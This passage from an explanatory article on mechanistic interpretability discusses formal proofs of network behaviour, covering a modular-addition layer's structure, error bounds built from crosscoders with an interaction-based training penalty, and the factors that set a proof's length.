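This layer's simplicity comes from a relationship between two matrices on either side of a nonlinear step, so it can't be measured by any count made on either matrix alone, such as rank or the number of nonzero weights. As an example (not from the paper), suppose we shuffle the output weights among the neurons that share a frequency, so that each neuron gets another neuron's output angle. The output matrix keeps the same rank, singular values and number of nonzero weights, and the number of active neurons doesn't change. But the output angles are no longer twice the input angles, so the sum no longer approximates the integral, the layer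 stops adding, and the short proof no longer works.

The explanation is incomplete. A ReLU is half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and the main error limits cover only the absolute-value half. If that half acted alone, the scores for the right answer would shrink for certain values of a − b. A formula without this weakness fits the network's outputs better, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker response in most neurons at twice their main frequency, which helps where the main response is weak. They have not yet proved a limit for the whole network's output that includes every term.

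### Proofs from crosscoders

People had to devise all of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how one could build a proof from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The paper also reports an earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that, for networks that learn the multiplication rules of mathematical groups, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length.

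The crosscoder proof bounds the error one layer at a time. The error after a layer is at most K times the error before it, plus any new error the layer adds, where K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. These factors multiply across layers, so if K were 3 in each of ten layers, the proof would have to allow for an initial error growing 59,049-fold, even if errors hardly grew in practice. The guarantees are still too loose to be useful for whole models, but they are informative for single layers of neurons.

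Part of the new error comes from latents that affect the same neuron. The proof treats each neuron as if only the latent with the strongest effect on it mattered, and counts the effects of the others as interaction. Like Bushnaq and colleagues' interaction score for subcomponents, this count ignores signs, so it includes an interaction even when the effects simply add together.

This error can be used directly as a training penalty, unlike a proof's length. In a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories, the strongest latent supplied on average 30% of a neuron's total input by magnitude. Penalising the input from the other latents raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron in the second layer preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.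 A stronger penalty halved the quality of the full reconstruction in that layer, though a language model could still explain the latents about as easily as before.

### What the length of a proof depends on

A proof's length means little without its guarantee, since proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Comparing two networks therefore requires fixing either the proof length or the guarantee. It also requires stating exactly what the network should do and on which inputs. This is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. For a language model, the natural choice is prediction loss on a dataset, which combines everything the model does into one measure.

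Proof length also depends on which proofs researchers have found. As with Kolmogorov complexity, any known example gives only an upper limit, and a cleverer proof might be much shorter. The guarantee doubled from 34.9% to 70.2% without any change to the models. A long proof may therefore mean that the computation is complicated, that nobody has understood it yet, or that it contains noise that no short proof can account for.

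Even a complete explanation may take a lot of work to check. Someone who knows that a 768 × 768 rotation and its inverse cancel out still has to confirm this from the weights. The direct way is to multiply the two matrices, which takes about 453 million multiplications. If the network instead stores the identity as a single matrix, checking its 589,824 entries is enough. Proof length therefore depends on how a network computes a function, as well as on which function it computes.

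For parameter decomposition, the main difficulty is that a proof covers a whole behavior, while APD, SPD and VPD need a score for each component. One could score a component by how much longer the proof becomes when it can't use an explanation of that component. But the score would depend on what the proof already explains. In the models that find the largest number, a description of the attention scores that takes few operations to check doesn't change how the total number of operations grows as long as the copying step still takes v²d operations. If someone found aRELATIVELY short proof for the copying step, the same description of the attention scores could make the whole proof much shorter.
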